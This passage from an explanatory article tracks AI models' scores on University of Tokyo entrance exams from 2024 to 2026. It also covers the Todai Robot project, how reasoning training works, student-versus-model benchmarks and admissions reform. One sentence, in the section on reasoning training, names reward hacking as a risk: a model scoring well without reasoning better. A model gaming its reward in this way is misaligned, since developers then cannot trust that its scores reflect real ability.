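There is less reason to distrust the models' ranking. Nagase says it uses AI from several companies and isn't tied to any one of them, so it had no obvious motive to put Claude first.

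### What holds up in both tests?

Every model in both tests scored high enough to pass every Tokyo category, including Science III. This result is much firmer than ChatGPT's exact lead over the best applicant because it held across different companies' models, different markers and different ways of presenting the questions.

The models were also strong in mathematics in both tests. All three models that Toshin tested got full marks on the humanities mathematics paper, as ChatGPT did in LifePrompt's test. Gemini got full marks on three of LifePrompt's four mathematics papers, so it must have done so on at least one of Tokyo's two.

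It is a little less certain that the models beat the best applicant, because the models Toshin tested have no Common Test scores to complete their totals. Claude probably would have done so anyway. If it earned about 390 written marks on the science track, it needed only 64 of the 110 Common Test points (58 percent) to beat the best applicant's 453.60. The average human candidate scored roughly that percentage in January.

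The tests don't reliably show which company had the best model for these exams. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each came first on at least one University of Tokyo total, and the winner depended on the track, the model version and whether the total included January's marks.

Both tests showed that the models could improve in Japanese history. Gemini scored 70 percent, the lower of its two reported history marks, which is consistent with Nagase's complaint about answers that only summarised the sources. Claude had the best Japanese history mark of LifePrompt's three models, but Nagase had seen the same problem in the newer Claude a few weeks before LifePrompt published its results.

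## How did ChatGPT go from failing in 2024 to the top score in 2026?

In 2011, long before ChatGPT existed, Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) began trying to build a computer system that could pass the University of Tokyo's entrance exam. It called the effort the Todai Robot Project, after the university's Japanese nickname. The system took mock entrance exams every year from 2013.

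*センター試験模試 6 科目で偏差値 50 以上* (2016), NII's release on that year's results, explains that the institute mainly wanted an objective record of AI's progress, which could help answer questions such as which kinds of work machines might take over. Exams suited this purpose because they demand many skills at once and produce marks that researchers can compare with people's.

### How far did the Todai Robot get?

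The system, nicknamed Torobo-kun, was a collection of separate programs. Universities and companies worked on the subjects that suited their research, and NII counted the best team's score in each. In mathematics, one program translated the Japanese question into a formal language and another solved it with computer algebra. The algebra program was reliable only when the first program had translated the question correctly.

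In 2016 Torobo-kun took a national mock of the machine-marked exam that preceded the Common Test, and mock versions of three Tokyo papers.

| Paper (points available) | Torobo-kun | Average student |
|---|---|---|
| National mock, total (950) | 525 | 454.8 |
| – world history (100) | 77 | 44.8 |
| – Japanese (200) | 96 | 96.8 |
| – written English (200) | 95 | 92.9 |
| – English listening (50) | 14 | 26.3 |
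| Mock Tokyo, science mathematics (120) | 80 | 30.8 |
| Mock Tokyo, humanities mathematics (80) | 46 | 19.9 |
| Mock Tokyo, world history (60) | 16 | 14.5 |

(The release also gives 437.8 as the average total for the national mock, but the averages for the eight papers add up to 454.8.)

With 525 points, Torobo-kun had at least an 80 percent chance of a place at 512 of Japan's 584 private universities, but at only 23 of its 172 national and public ones. On the national mock, people helped by translating the physics questions into the formal language by hand and correcting some of the translations in mathematics. Without those corrections, it would have scored 43 on each of the two mathematics papers instead of 70 and 59. It had no such help on the mock Tokyo science paper, where it solved four of the six questions completely and left the other two blank.

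After these results, the team gave up on getting Torobo-kun into the University of Tokyo. The release doesn't give a reason, but the figures suggest that the program had stopped gaining on human students. Its standard score, on a scale where the average student gets 50, was 57.8 in 2015 and 57.1 in 2016. It did best on questions that only required recalling a fact or solving an equation. It was average or worse in Japanese and English, which made up almost half of the national mock exam, and better algebra software would not have improved its reading.

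### What happened in LifePrompt's three trials?

LifePrompt could skip most of this work because it was testing general-purpose models that other companies had built. The table shows how OpenAI's models did.

| Year | OpenAI model | Science total (of 550) | Science III passing minimum | Difference | Humanities total (of 550) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4 | below 314 | 380.48 | more than 66 below | below 331 |
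| 2025 | o1 | 374 | 368.67 | 5 above | not reported |
| 2026 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 503.59 | about 346 | about 158 above | 452 |

No press report gives GPT-4's totals, but Japan Forward's *ChatGPT Tops University of Tokyo Entrance Exams* reports that it failed every category, so its totals must have been below every passing minimum. The lowest minimums that year were 314.14 on the science track (Science II) and 331.02 on the humanities track (Humanities I), according to the University of Tokyo's official figures. ChatGPT therefore gained at least 189 points in science and 121 in humanities over two years.

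Reports conflict about 2025. Asia News Network quotes a LifePrompt official saying that "last year" ChatGPT was not even within range of passing. Kyodo News says o1 cleared the passing threshold for the first time in 2025.

The scores support Kyodo News's report. An April 2025 slide deck from the University of Tokyo's Matsuo-Iwasawa Lab, *AIの最新動向とエコシステムの展開*, reproduces the results that Nikkei published earlier that month. That trial had the same three partners as the 2026 one, and Kawaijuku's teachers marked the answers. OpenAI's o1 scored 374 out of 550, and DeepSeek's R1 scored 369. The official minimum for Science III was 368.67, so both passed.

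The official's remark makes sense if it describes 2024. The same sentence says ChatGPT took "only two years" to reach the top score, counting from the 2024 failure. The official may have misspoken, or the translation may have turned "the year before last" into "last year".

Still, o1 only just passed Science III, and R1 passed by less than one point. The same rough calculation as for GPT-5.2, with 40 questions worth 11 points each, suggests that o1's total would typically vary by more than 30 points between attempts, so a second run could easily have failed. Its passes in the other two science categories were much safer. In Science I, it scored 53 points above the minimum and 25 above the average for admitted students.

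The reports don't say who marked the 2024 answers.

### How did the Common Test scores change?

Kyodo News reports that ChatGPT scored 66 percent in 2024, 91 percent in 2025 and 97 percent in 2026 in the Common Test subjects that Humanities I applicants usually take. ReseMom (2025), an education news site, reports that the score rose by 24.4 percentage points from 2024 to 2025.

In 2024, ChatGPT scored 66 percent, well below the 80 percent average for applicants to Tokyo's Humanities I. An applicant with that score couldn't have sat the written exam for Humanities III, where the lowest score to pass the first cut was 69 percent. A year later, ChatGPT scored five points above the average Humanities I applicant who passed the first cut.

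The 2025 test seems to have been slightly easier for Tokyo's applicants, which could explain a little of that jump. In the four categories with a first cut in both years, the average score of applicants who passed it rose by 1 to 3.5 percentage points. That leaves at least 20 points of ChatGPT's rise unexplained. ChatGPT also improved in 2026, when the test was harder for students.

ChatGPT lost 34 percent of the marks on the Common Test in 2024, 9 percent in 2025 and 3 percent in 2026, so it cut its losses by roughly three-quarters and then by two-thirds. Its gain shrank from 25 percentage points to six, but it had only nine left to gain in 2026. The written exam left much more room for improvement, and ChatGPT made a very large gain on it from 2025 to 2026.

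### Which subjects improved most?

Mathematics contributed by far the most to ChatGPT's rise from failing in 2024 to the top score in 2026. The science totals can be split into three parts if o1's score of 91 percent on the Common Test was about the same for science subjects.

| Part of the science total | 2025 (o1) | 2026 (GPT-5.2 Thinking) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Test (110) | 100 | 107 | 6 |
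| Mathematics (120) | 38 | 120 | 82 |
| Japanese, English and two sciences (320) | 236 | 277 | 41 |
| Total (550) | 374 | 504 | 130 |

(The estimates are rounded, so the parts may not add up exactly.)

Mathematics accounts for more than 60 percent of the gain. o1 could pass Science III with 38 out of 120 in mathematics because it was already earning about 74 percent of the marks on the other written papers, as the table shows, and because most human applicants also do badly in mathematics.

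Torobo-kun scored 80 on a mock version of the science mathematics paper nine years before o1 scored 38 on the real one. The papers and markers were different, so this doesn't prove that the older system was better at mathematics. But it shows that a program built for one subject could do well in it while a general model that was much more capable in other ways struggled.

ChatGPT's combined mark on the other written papers rose from 74 to about 87 percent. No source gives separate 2025 marks for English, Japanese and the sciences, so we can't tell which improved most. Japanese probably still had the most room for improvement in 2026, since ChatGPT's estimated mark was 76 percent, compared with about 90 percent or more in the others.

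History showed the least sign of progress. GPT-5.2 scored 25 percent in world history, or 15 points out of 60, one fewer than Torobo-kun earned on the mock paper in 2016. The press reports don't include LifePrompt's 2025 mark for world history, so ChatGPT may have improved from an even lower score or got worse.

The 25 percent looks a little better next to students' mock exam results. The average student who took the 2016 mock earned 24 percent in world history, and only 4.6 of the 20 points for the long essay. On another cram school's mock in 2015, students averaged 4.3 out of 26 for the long essay. Cram schools evidently mark these essays strictly, so loose argument alone could lose an essay more marks than one might expect, though it is still strange that Gemini got 80 percent on the 2026 paper.

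### What changed in the models?

The clearest difference between GPT-4 and its two successors is that OpenAI trained o1 and GPT-5.2 Thinking to reason at length before answering. GPT-4 could write out its steps if a user asked, but OpenAI had not trained it to search for a solution, notice a mistake and start again.

Slides from NII (2025) describe several ways to get better reasoning from a language model. One is to generate many answers and have a person or another AI choose the best. Another is to explore possible answers as a branching tree, as game-playing programs do with moves. With ordinary text, the tree quickly becomes unmanageable, because a model that can choose from 100,000 tokens at each step has 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token passages. According to the slides, tree search therefore suits only limited tasks such as mathematics and programming.

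OpenAI uses the third method, reinforcement learning, for its reasoning models. According to the slides, it works well only if the problems have clear answers and are at least as hard as the original model can handle, since the model learns little from problems it always gets right.

Developers can reward individual reasoning steps as well as the final answer. The model then gets feedback more often, which makes training more stable. The risk is reward hacking, where the model finds ways to score well without reasoning better.

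These conditions fit the pattern of marks, because mathematics has clear answers, unlike history essays. One history question in the NII slides is which factor contributed most to the fall of the Roman Empire. The slides give three sample answers: a mixture of internal decay and invasion, an overgrown bureaucracy, and the spread of Christianity. All three are reasonable, so a developer can't use an answer key to decide which to reward and has to rely on a person's or another model's judgement, which is slower or less reliable.

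R1, another company's reasoning model, finished only five points behind o1, which is further evidence that reasoning training mattered. But both models were newer than GPT-4 and differed from it in other ways, and LifePrompt's results can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of reasoning training.

Reasoning training alone also can't explain the rise from 2025 to 2026, because o1 already had it. OpenAI must have improved the method, the underlying model or both. According to the teachers' account in Asia Business Daily, the 2026 model also justified its steps more fully. Training a model only to reach the right number does little to encourage fuller justifications.

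The improvement in written Japanese was probably of the same kind. GPT-4 could already write fluent sentences, and the teachers praised better arguments rather than better grammar.

IntelliNews attributes ChatGPT's gains in mathematics on the Common Test to faster processing and better reading comprehension. Better reading is plausible, because those questions often put the mathematics in a long passage. Speed is less convincing, because a faster model doesn't get more questions right unless it uses the time it saves to do more working.

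### Did the models get better at reading images?

Newer models probably did get better at interpreting images, though the evidence comes from outside the entrance exam trials. Yuichiro Hirano and colleagues at the University of Tokyo tested eight language models on Japan's board exam for radiologists. OpenAI's o3, released between o1 and GPT-5.2, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better than the models in the group's June 2024 report, according to AuntMinnie's *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam*. Earlier models had passed text-based radiology exams but were unimpressive at interpreting images.

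A radiology exam also tests medical knowledge, so some of that gain may not come from better vision. Reading a scan is also different from reading a page of vertical Japanese or a geometric figure. GPT-5.2's full marks in mathematics are better evidence that it could read exam pages, though Nagase still listed figures as one of the models' weaknesses.

The reports don't explain how LifePrompt supplied the questions in 2024 and 2025, so it is hard to tell how many points better image reading added between the years. R1 could process only text, so unlike the 2026 models, it must have received the pages converted to text and couldn't have seen the figures. If o1 also received text, GPT-5.2 had the harder task and improved more than the scores indicate. If o1 received images, it may have lost some marks in mathematics by misreading symbols.

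### How far can the yearly scores be compared?

The difference between ChatGPT's score and the passing minimum is a better measure of its improvement than the raw total, because the exam was different each year. The Science III minimum fell by about 34 points between 2024 and 2026. ChatGPT went from more than 66 points below the minimum to about 158 above it, a gain of at least 224 points, compared with 189 in the raw total. This comparison assumes that papers that are hard for people are also hard for models, which is only partly true. For example, a model doesn't run out of time, so a longer paper lowers its score less.

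Even if Kawaijuku marked more generously in 2026 than in 2025, that could hardly account for a 130-point gain. The comparison with 2024 is weaker because the exact totals and the identity of the markers are missing for that year. The Common Test results, which don't depend on a marker's judgement, also show a large improvement between 2024 and 2025.

LifePrompt may also have written better prompts after seeing where answers lost marks in the two previous rounds. It blocked search engines in the January 2026 trial, according to Kyodo News, so ChatGPT didn't get its 97 percent by looking up answers. If LifePrompt also blocked them for the written exam, that would remove the main worry about leaked solutions.

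Testing more models each year could inflate the top score, because the best of three models will usually beat a single entry. The effect was small here, since the top two models were five points apart on the science track in 2025 and seven in 2026. The series in the table also follows only OpenAI's models, rather than whichever company did best each year.

The improvement from failing every category in 2024 to beating every admitted applicant in 2026 represents closer to three years of development than two. OpenAI first released GPT-4 in March 2023 and later updated it, so the version that failed in 2024 belonged to a family already about a year old. OpenAI released the full version of o1 in December 2024, so o1 was as new when it took the exam as GPT-5.2 was.

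## What does a top exam score say about the model, and about the exam?

People interpret ChatGPT's result in two main ways. One is that the model must be able to reason and write at the level Tokyo's papers require, because they call for proofs, translations and essays, and it outscored every admitted applicant. Nikkei took roughly this view when it wrote that any of the three models was good enough for medical school, according to Asia Business Daily.

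The other interpretation starts from what an entrance exam is for. The University of Tokyo uses two days of questions, such as counting the divisors of 2800, to estimate how well an applicant will cope with several years of study. This works because, in people, the abilities that the exam tests usually come with others that it doesn't test. A student who can write a full proof can almost certainly also copy out a sentence correctly, but a language model might write the proof well and copy the sentence badly.

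In test design, validity is the evidence that a score means what its users think it means. For an entrance exam, that evidence comes from human applicants, and nobody knows in advance how much of it applies to a model.

Torobo-kun did far better than the average student in mathematics but was only average in Japanese, so its score in one subject was a poor guide to its score in another. Because today's models answer every subject with one system instead of a set of specialised programs, newer evidence is needed to tell whether the same is true of them.

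### Do models and students find the same questions hard?

The most useful comparison is *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (Takami, Tateisi and colleagues, 2026). It uses the 2022 edition of Japan's National Assessment of Academic Ability, which the education ministry gives to every student in the last year of middle school. The test had 44 questions in science, mathematics and Japanese, and the researchers had data on how 928,509 students answered them.

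The researchers gave the same questions, with their pictures, to nine commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and to two smaller models that anyone can download. They prompted the models to give a single letter or a one-line answer, with no explanation. Two of the researchers then marked the written answers against the official criteria.

| Subject (number of questions) | Written answers: students | Written answers: models | Multiple choice: students | Multiple choice: models |
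|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science (21) | 58% | 62% | 42% | 65% |
| Mathematics (14) | 53% | 73% | 49% | 83% |
| Japanese (9) | 71% | 28% | 68% | 82% |

(The model columns are averages for the nine commercial models. The students' multiple-choice figures follow from the published averages for each subject.)

On the written questions, students did best in Japanese and worst in mathematics, and the order was exactly reversed for the models. No model got more than 37.5 percent of the written Japanese questions right. The second interpretation predicts this kind of mismatch between students and models.

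The individual failures are odd too. Every model failed the question that asked for words in kanji, the Chinese characters used in Japanese. When asked to quote a sentence from an image, some models made up a plausible one. Most models also missed a multiple-choice question about why a handwritten character looked unbalanced.

The Japanese result is based on only four written questions, though, and the models beat the students on the five multiple-choice ones. Converting the papers may also have lowered the models' scores, because the converted questions don't mark the exact spot in a figure that they refer to. GPT-5 very likely knows the kanji in a middle school test. But the questions and official answers had been public since 2022, so the models may have seen them in training, which should have helped.

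The researchers also reran the test without the pictures. The models' average on the multiple-choice questions fell only from 73 to 67 percent, and in Japanese it rose slightly. A model can therefore answer correctly without the diagram a student would rely on. Takami and colleagues think the models use patterns in the wording, and they point to three science questions that required careful reading of diagrams or scales. Many students missed these questions, and the models were split on them.

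They don't calculate how closely the difficulty of each question for students matches its difficulty for models, so the benchmark doesn't fully settle the matter. It does contain the data for a better test. One mathematics question asks students to show that two even numbers with a difference of 4 always add up to a multiple of 4. The proof is short:

**2n + (2n + 4) = 4n + 4 = 4(n + 1)**

In one sample wrong answer, 2n + 4 becomes 6n and the final result is 8n. About 20 percent of students left the question blank. If a model made similar mistakes, that would suggest it gets algebra wrong for reasons similar to the students'. Takami and colleagues propose comparing the model's mistakes with the students', but they haven't yet done so.

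### What else affects a model's score?

In Jung's trial on South Korea's university entrance exam, the paid Claude model answered every question correctly, while the free version of ChatGPT missed 14 of the 46 mathematics questions. This suggests that a paid model is much better at mathematics than a free one.

But ChatGPT gave a wrong answer to only two of those 14 questions and marked the other 12 as unconfirmed. It was right on 94 percent of the questions it did answer. A chatbot may leave questions unanswered because of a problem with the file, whereas a teacher can reasonably assume that a student who leaves 12 blank found them too hard or ran out of time. By Claude's account, the formulas in the exam's PDF came through as garbled text, so it converted the pages to images and worked from those. Claude also used Python to check two probability questions by listing every possibility.

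Jung doesn't report why ChatGPT left its 12 answers unconfirmed, and a chatbot's explanation of its own work isn't very reliable. Still, the trial tested each product's file handling and tools as well as the model's mathematics. Perplexity, another free service, skipped only two questions, one with a chart and one with a function graph, because it couldn't recover the pictures from the file.

Images affected models' performance even more clearly on Iran's doctoral entrance exams. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad, 2026) tested four models on 433 multiple-choice questions in electrical and computer engineering, 171 of which depended on a figure. Every question was asked in both Persian and English.

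| Model | Overall | Text only | With a figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 84% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 83% | 72% |
| Grok 4 | 72% | 82% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 83% | 54% |

On questions without figures, the four models score almost the same. Nearly all of the gap between the top two and the other two comes from questions with figures, such as circuit diagrams and waveforms.

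Claude's results also show how a subject score can mislead. It scored 77 percent in computer engineering and 64 percent in electrical engineering, but the lower score mainly reflects difficulty reading diagrams. 61 percent of the electrical questions had a figure, compared with 23 percent of the computer ones, and Claude scored 80 percent on the electrical questions without a figure. A student with the same marks would probably need to study more electronics instead.

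The models were less consistent than their totals suggest. Each model answered between 14 and 20 percent of the questions correctly in one language but incorrectly in the other. These differences nearly cancelled out in the totals. Some of them may be due to chance, since Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad ran each question only once per language.

The researchers tested the models in October 2025, and newer models probably read figures better. They did not turn off web search, so the scores may be too high. They also had no scores from human applicants, so they decline to say whether any model performed at a human level.

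This evidence supports taking ChatGPT's Tokyo marks seriously, judging each exam paper separately. A complete proof is equally valid whether a person or an AI wrote it, and full marks in mathematics turned out to be a good sign of what AI could do outside exams. In *AIについての追記* (2026), a note for prospective graduate students, the University of Tokyo mathematician Hokuto Konno writes that AI's effect on mathematics passed a threshold in 2026. He adds that people can now get new results simply by putting unanswered questions to an AI.

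The combined total is less informative than the marks on individual exam papers. A person with 503 points would be strong in nearly every subject, but ChatGPT got full marks in mathematics and a quarter of the marks in world history. Anyone deciding whether to use a model for a task would learn more from its mark on the most similar exam paper, and more still from trying it on the task.

### Should universities keep the written exam?

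Japanese educators were debating what AI means for admissions before LifePrompt announced its result, and most of the proposals below are not direct responses to it.

ChatGPT's score doesn't make a supervised exam less fair, because applicants can't use ChatGPT in the exam hall. It's harder to decide whether universities should still select applicants for their ability to solve exam problems, now that a model can solve them too.

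Konno's argument supports a yes, although he is writing about graduate study and doesn't discuss entrance exams. He points out that machines have long been able to solve quadratic equations perfectly, yet nobody thinks students should skip learning how. In his view, people need to work through simple cases by hand to understand what a problem is. He suggests a strict test of understanding: whether you can explain every line to someone else without looking at anything. Tokyo's mathematics paper comes fairly close to that test, since applicants must write out full arguments unaided.

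Katsuya Uenoyama (2026), in *AI時代において重要となる教育とは*, wants education to concentrate on increasing students' motivation. He heads the AI company PKSHA Technology, and his paper is on the education ministry's website, though it is not ministry policy. He argues that AI has made knowledge easier to find and apply, so having knowledge is worth less than before, and deciding what to achieve and which questions to ask matters more. He bases his view partly on watching start-ups, where he thinks founders can learn most of the skills they need as they go.

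Founders are an unusual group, and PKSHA benefits if people believe that AI is changing everything. But both men value good questions. Konno would reply that someone with no experience of a subject can't ask an AI anything useful about it. If he is right, Uenoyama's goal is a reason to keep teaching and testing the basics. Many universities seem to have taken a position between the two men's. *AI時代の「考える力」* (2026), from Recruit, a company that publishes material for high school teachers, describes how universities first saw generative AI as a threat and then began looking for ways to use it well.

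### Should the questions change?

Issei Nishioka heads a foundation named after *Dragon Zakura*, a manga about getting into the University of Tokyo. In *｢共通テストがしんどい｣｢センター試験に戻せ｣という人ほど気づかない*, Nishioka (2026) defends the switch to the Common Test, which many people find exhausting, from its predecessor, which they want back. He attributes the change partly to progress in AI and partly to what society now expects of students.

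ChatGPT got 97 percent on the Common Test, so the exam clearly fails as a set of questions that AI can't answer. New questions would probably not stay ahead of the models for long either. Changing the questions makes more sense as a way to influence what students practise. Tokyo could, for instance, ask for more essays like the ones in world history because they teach people to connect facts, whether or not the next model can write them.

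### Should interviews and portfolios count for more?

Most students in Japan enter university without the main written exams. In 2026, 45.6 percent of the 651,138 new university students came through general selection, which is based mainly on exams, according to 日本時事新聞's *大学入学者、一般選抜は45.6％ 私立は37.7％で推薦と並ぶ 令和8年度* (2026). School recommendations accounted for 33.4 percent, and comprehensive selection, which combines documents and interviews, accounted for 21.0 percent.

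In a March 2026 document, the education ministry (MEXT) says universities need a wider range of selection methods and measures to assess applicants' thinking, judgement and expression as well as their knowledge.

The University of Tokyo's first new faculty in about 70 years will admit students without a written exam and ask them for a video in English and a record of their activities, according to Nishioka's *【東大入試で"動画提出"必須？】*. He thinks the university is looking for people who can identify social problems, act on them and work with others. AI may not be the main reason for the change. In a later article on new admissions at Tokyo and Tohoku universities, Nishioka points to worldwide competition for students and the loss of talented Japanese students to universities abroad.

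He expects academic ability to keep mattering. In *10年後の大学入試はどう変わるか*, he uses Tohoku University's reforms to argue that applicants will increasingly need both academic ability and motivation, even when they apply without the usual exam. Kawabata (2026) reports in *【大学受験2027】東大推薦2027年度は24％減、6年ぶり低水準に* that applications through the University of Tokyo's existing recommendation route fell by about 24 percent for 2027, to 202, the lowest number since at least 2021.

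Applicants prepare portfolios at home, where they can use AI. In an August 2024 survey at Kyushu Institute of Technology, 42.5 percent of first-year students said they had used generative AI before entering university. In *大学入学者選抜と生成AI*, Satoshi Kimura (2025) asks whether the institute and others can keep using statements of purpose. To study the problem, he and his colleagues mixed AI-written documents into a mock assessment.

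MEXT leaves the rules to each university, and its August 2025 guidance gives examples of very different policies. One university tells applicants to think for themselves but promises that using AI won't affect their marks. Another doesn't count AI-generated text as the applicant's own work and bans it unless the instructions allow it. That ban is hard to enforce because nobody watches the applicant write. An interview can help if the interviewer asks about the document in detail, but that takes far more staff time than marking a statement.

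Workload is a problem for written exams as well. The ministry is funding a project, led by Saga University with Tohoku and Kansai universities, on whether universities could use generative AI to set and mark exam questions. The ministry hopes to save staff time and reduce mistakes, but wants to examine the risks to fairness first.

The National Assessment benchmark gives one reason for caution. Takami and colleagues had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, mark the same written answers as two human markers. Across the 11 models tested, its marks correlated strongly with the human ones in science (0.90) and moderately in mathematics (0.60), but the correlation in Japanese was about zero. The Japanese figure is uncertain because it rests on only four written questions, but GPT-4o gave zero marks to several models whose answers the human markers had partly accepted.
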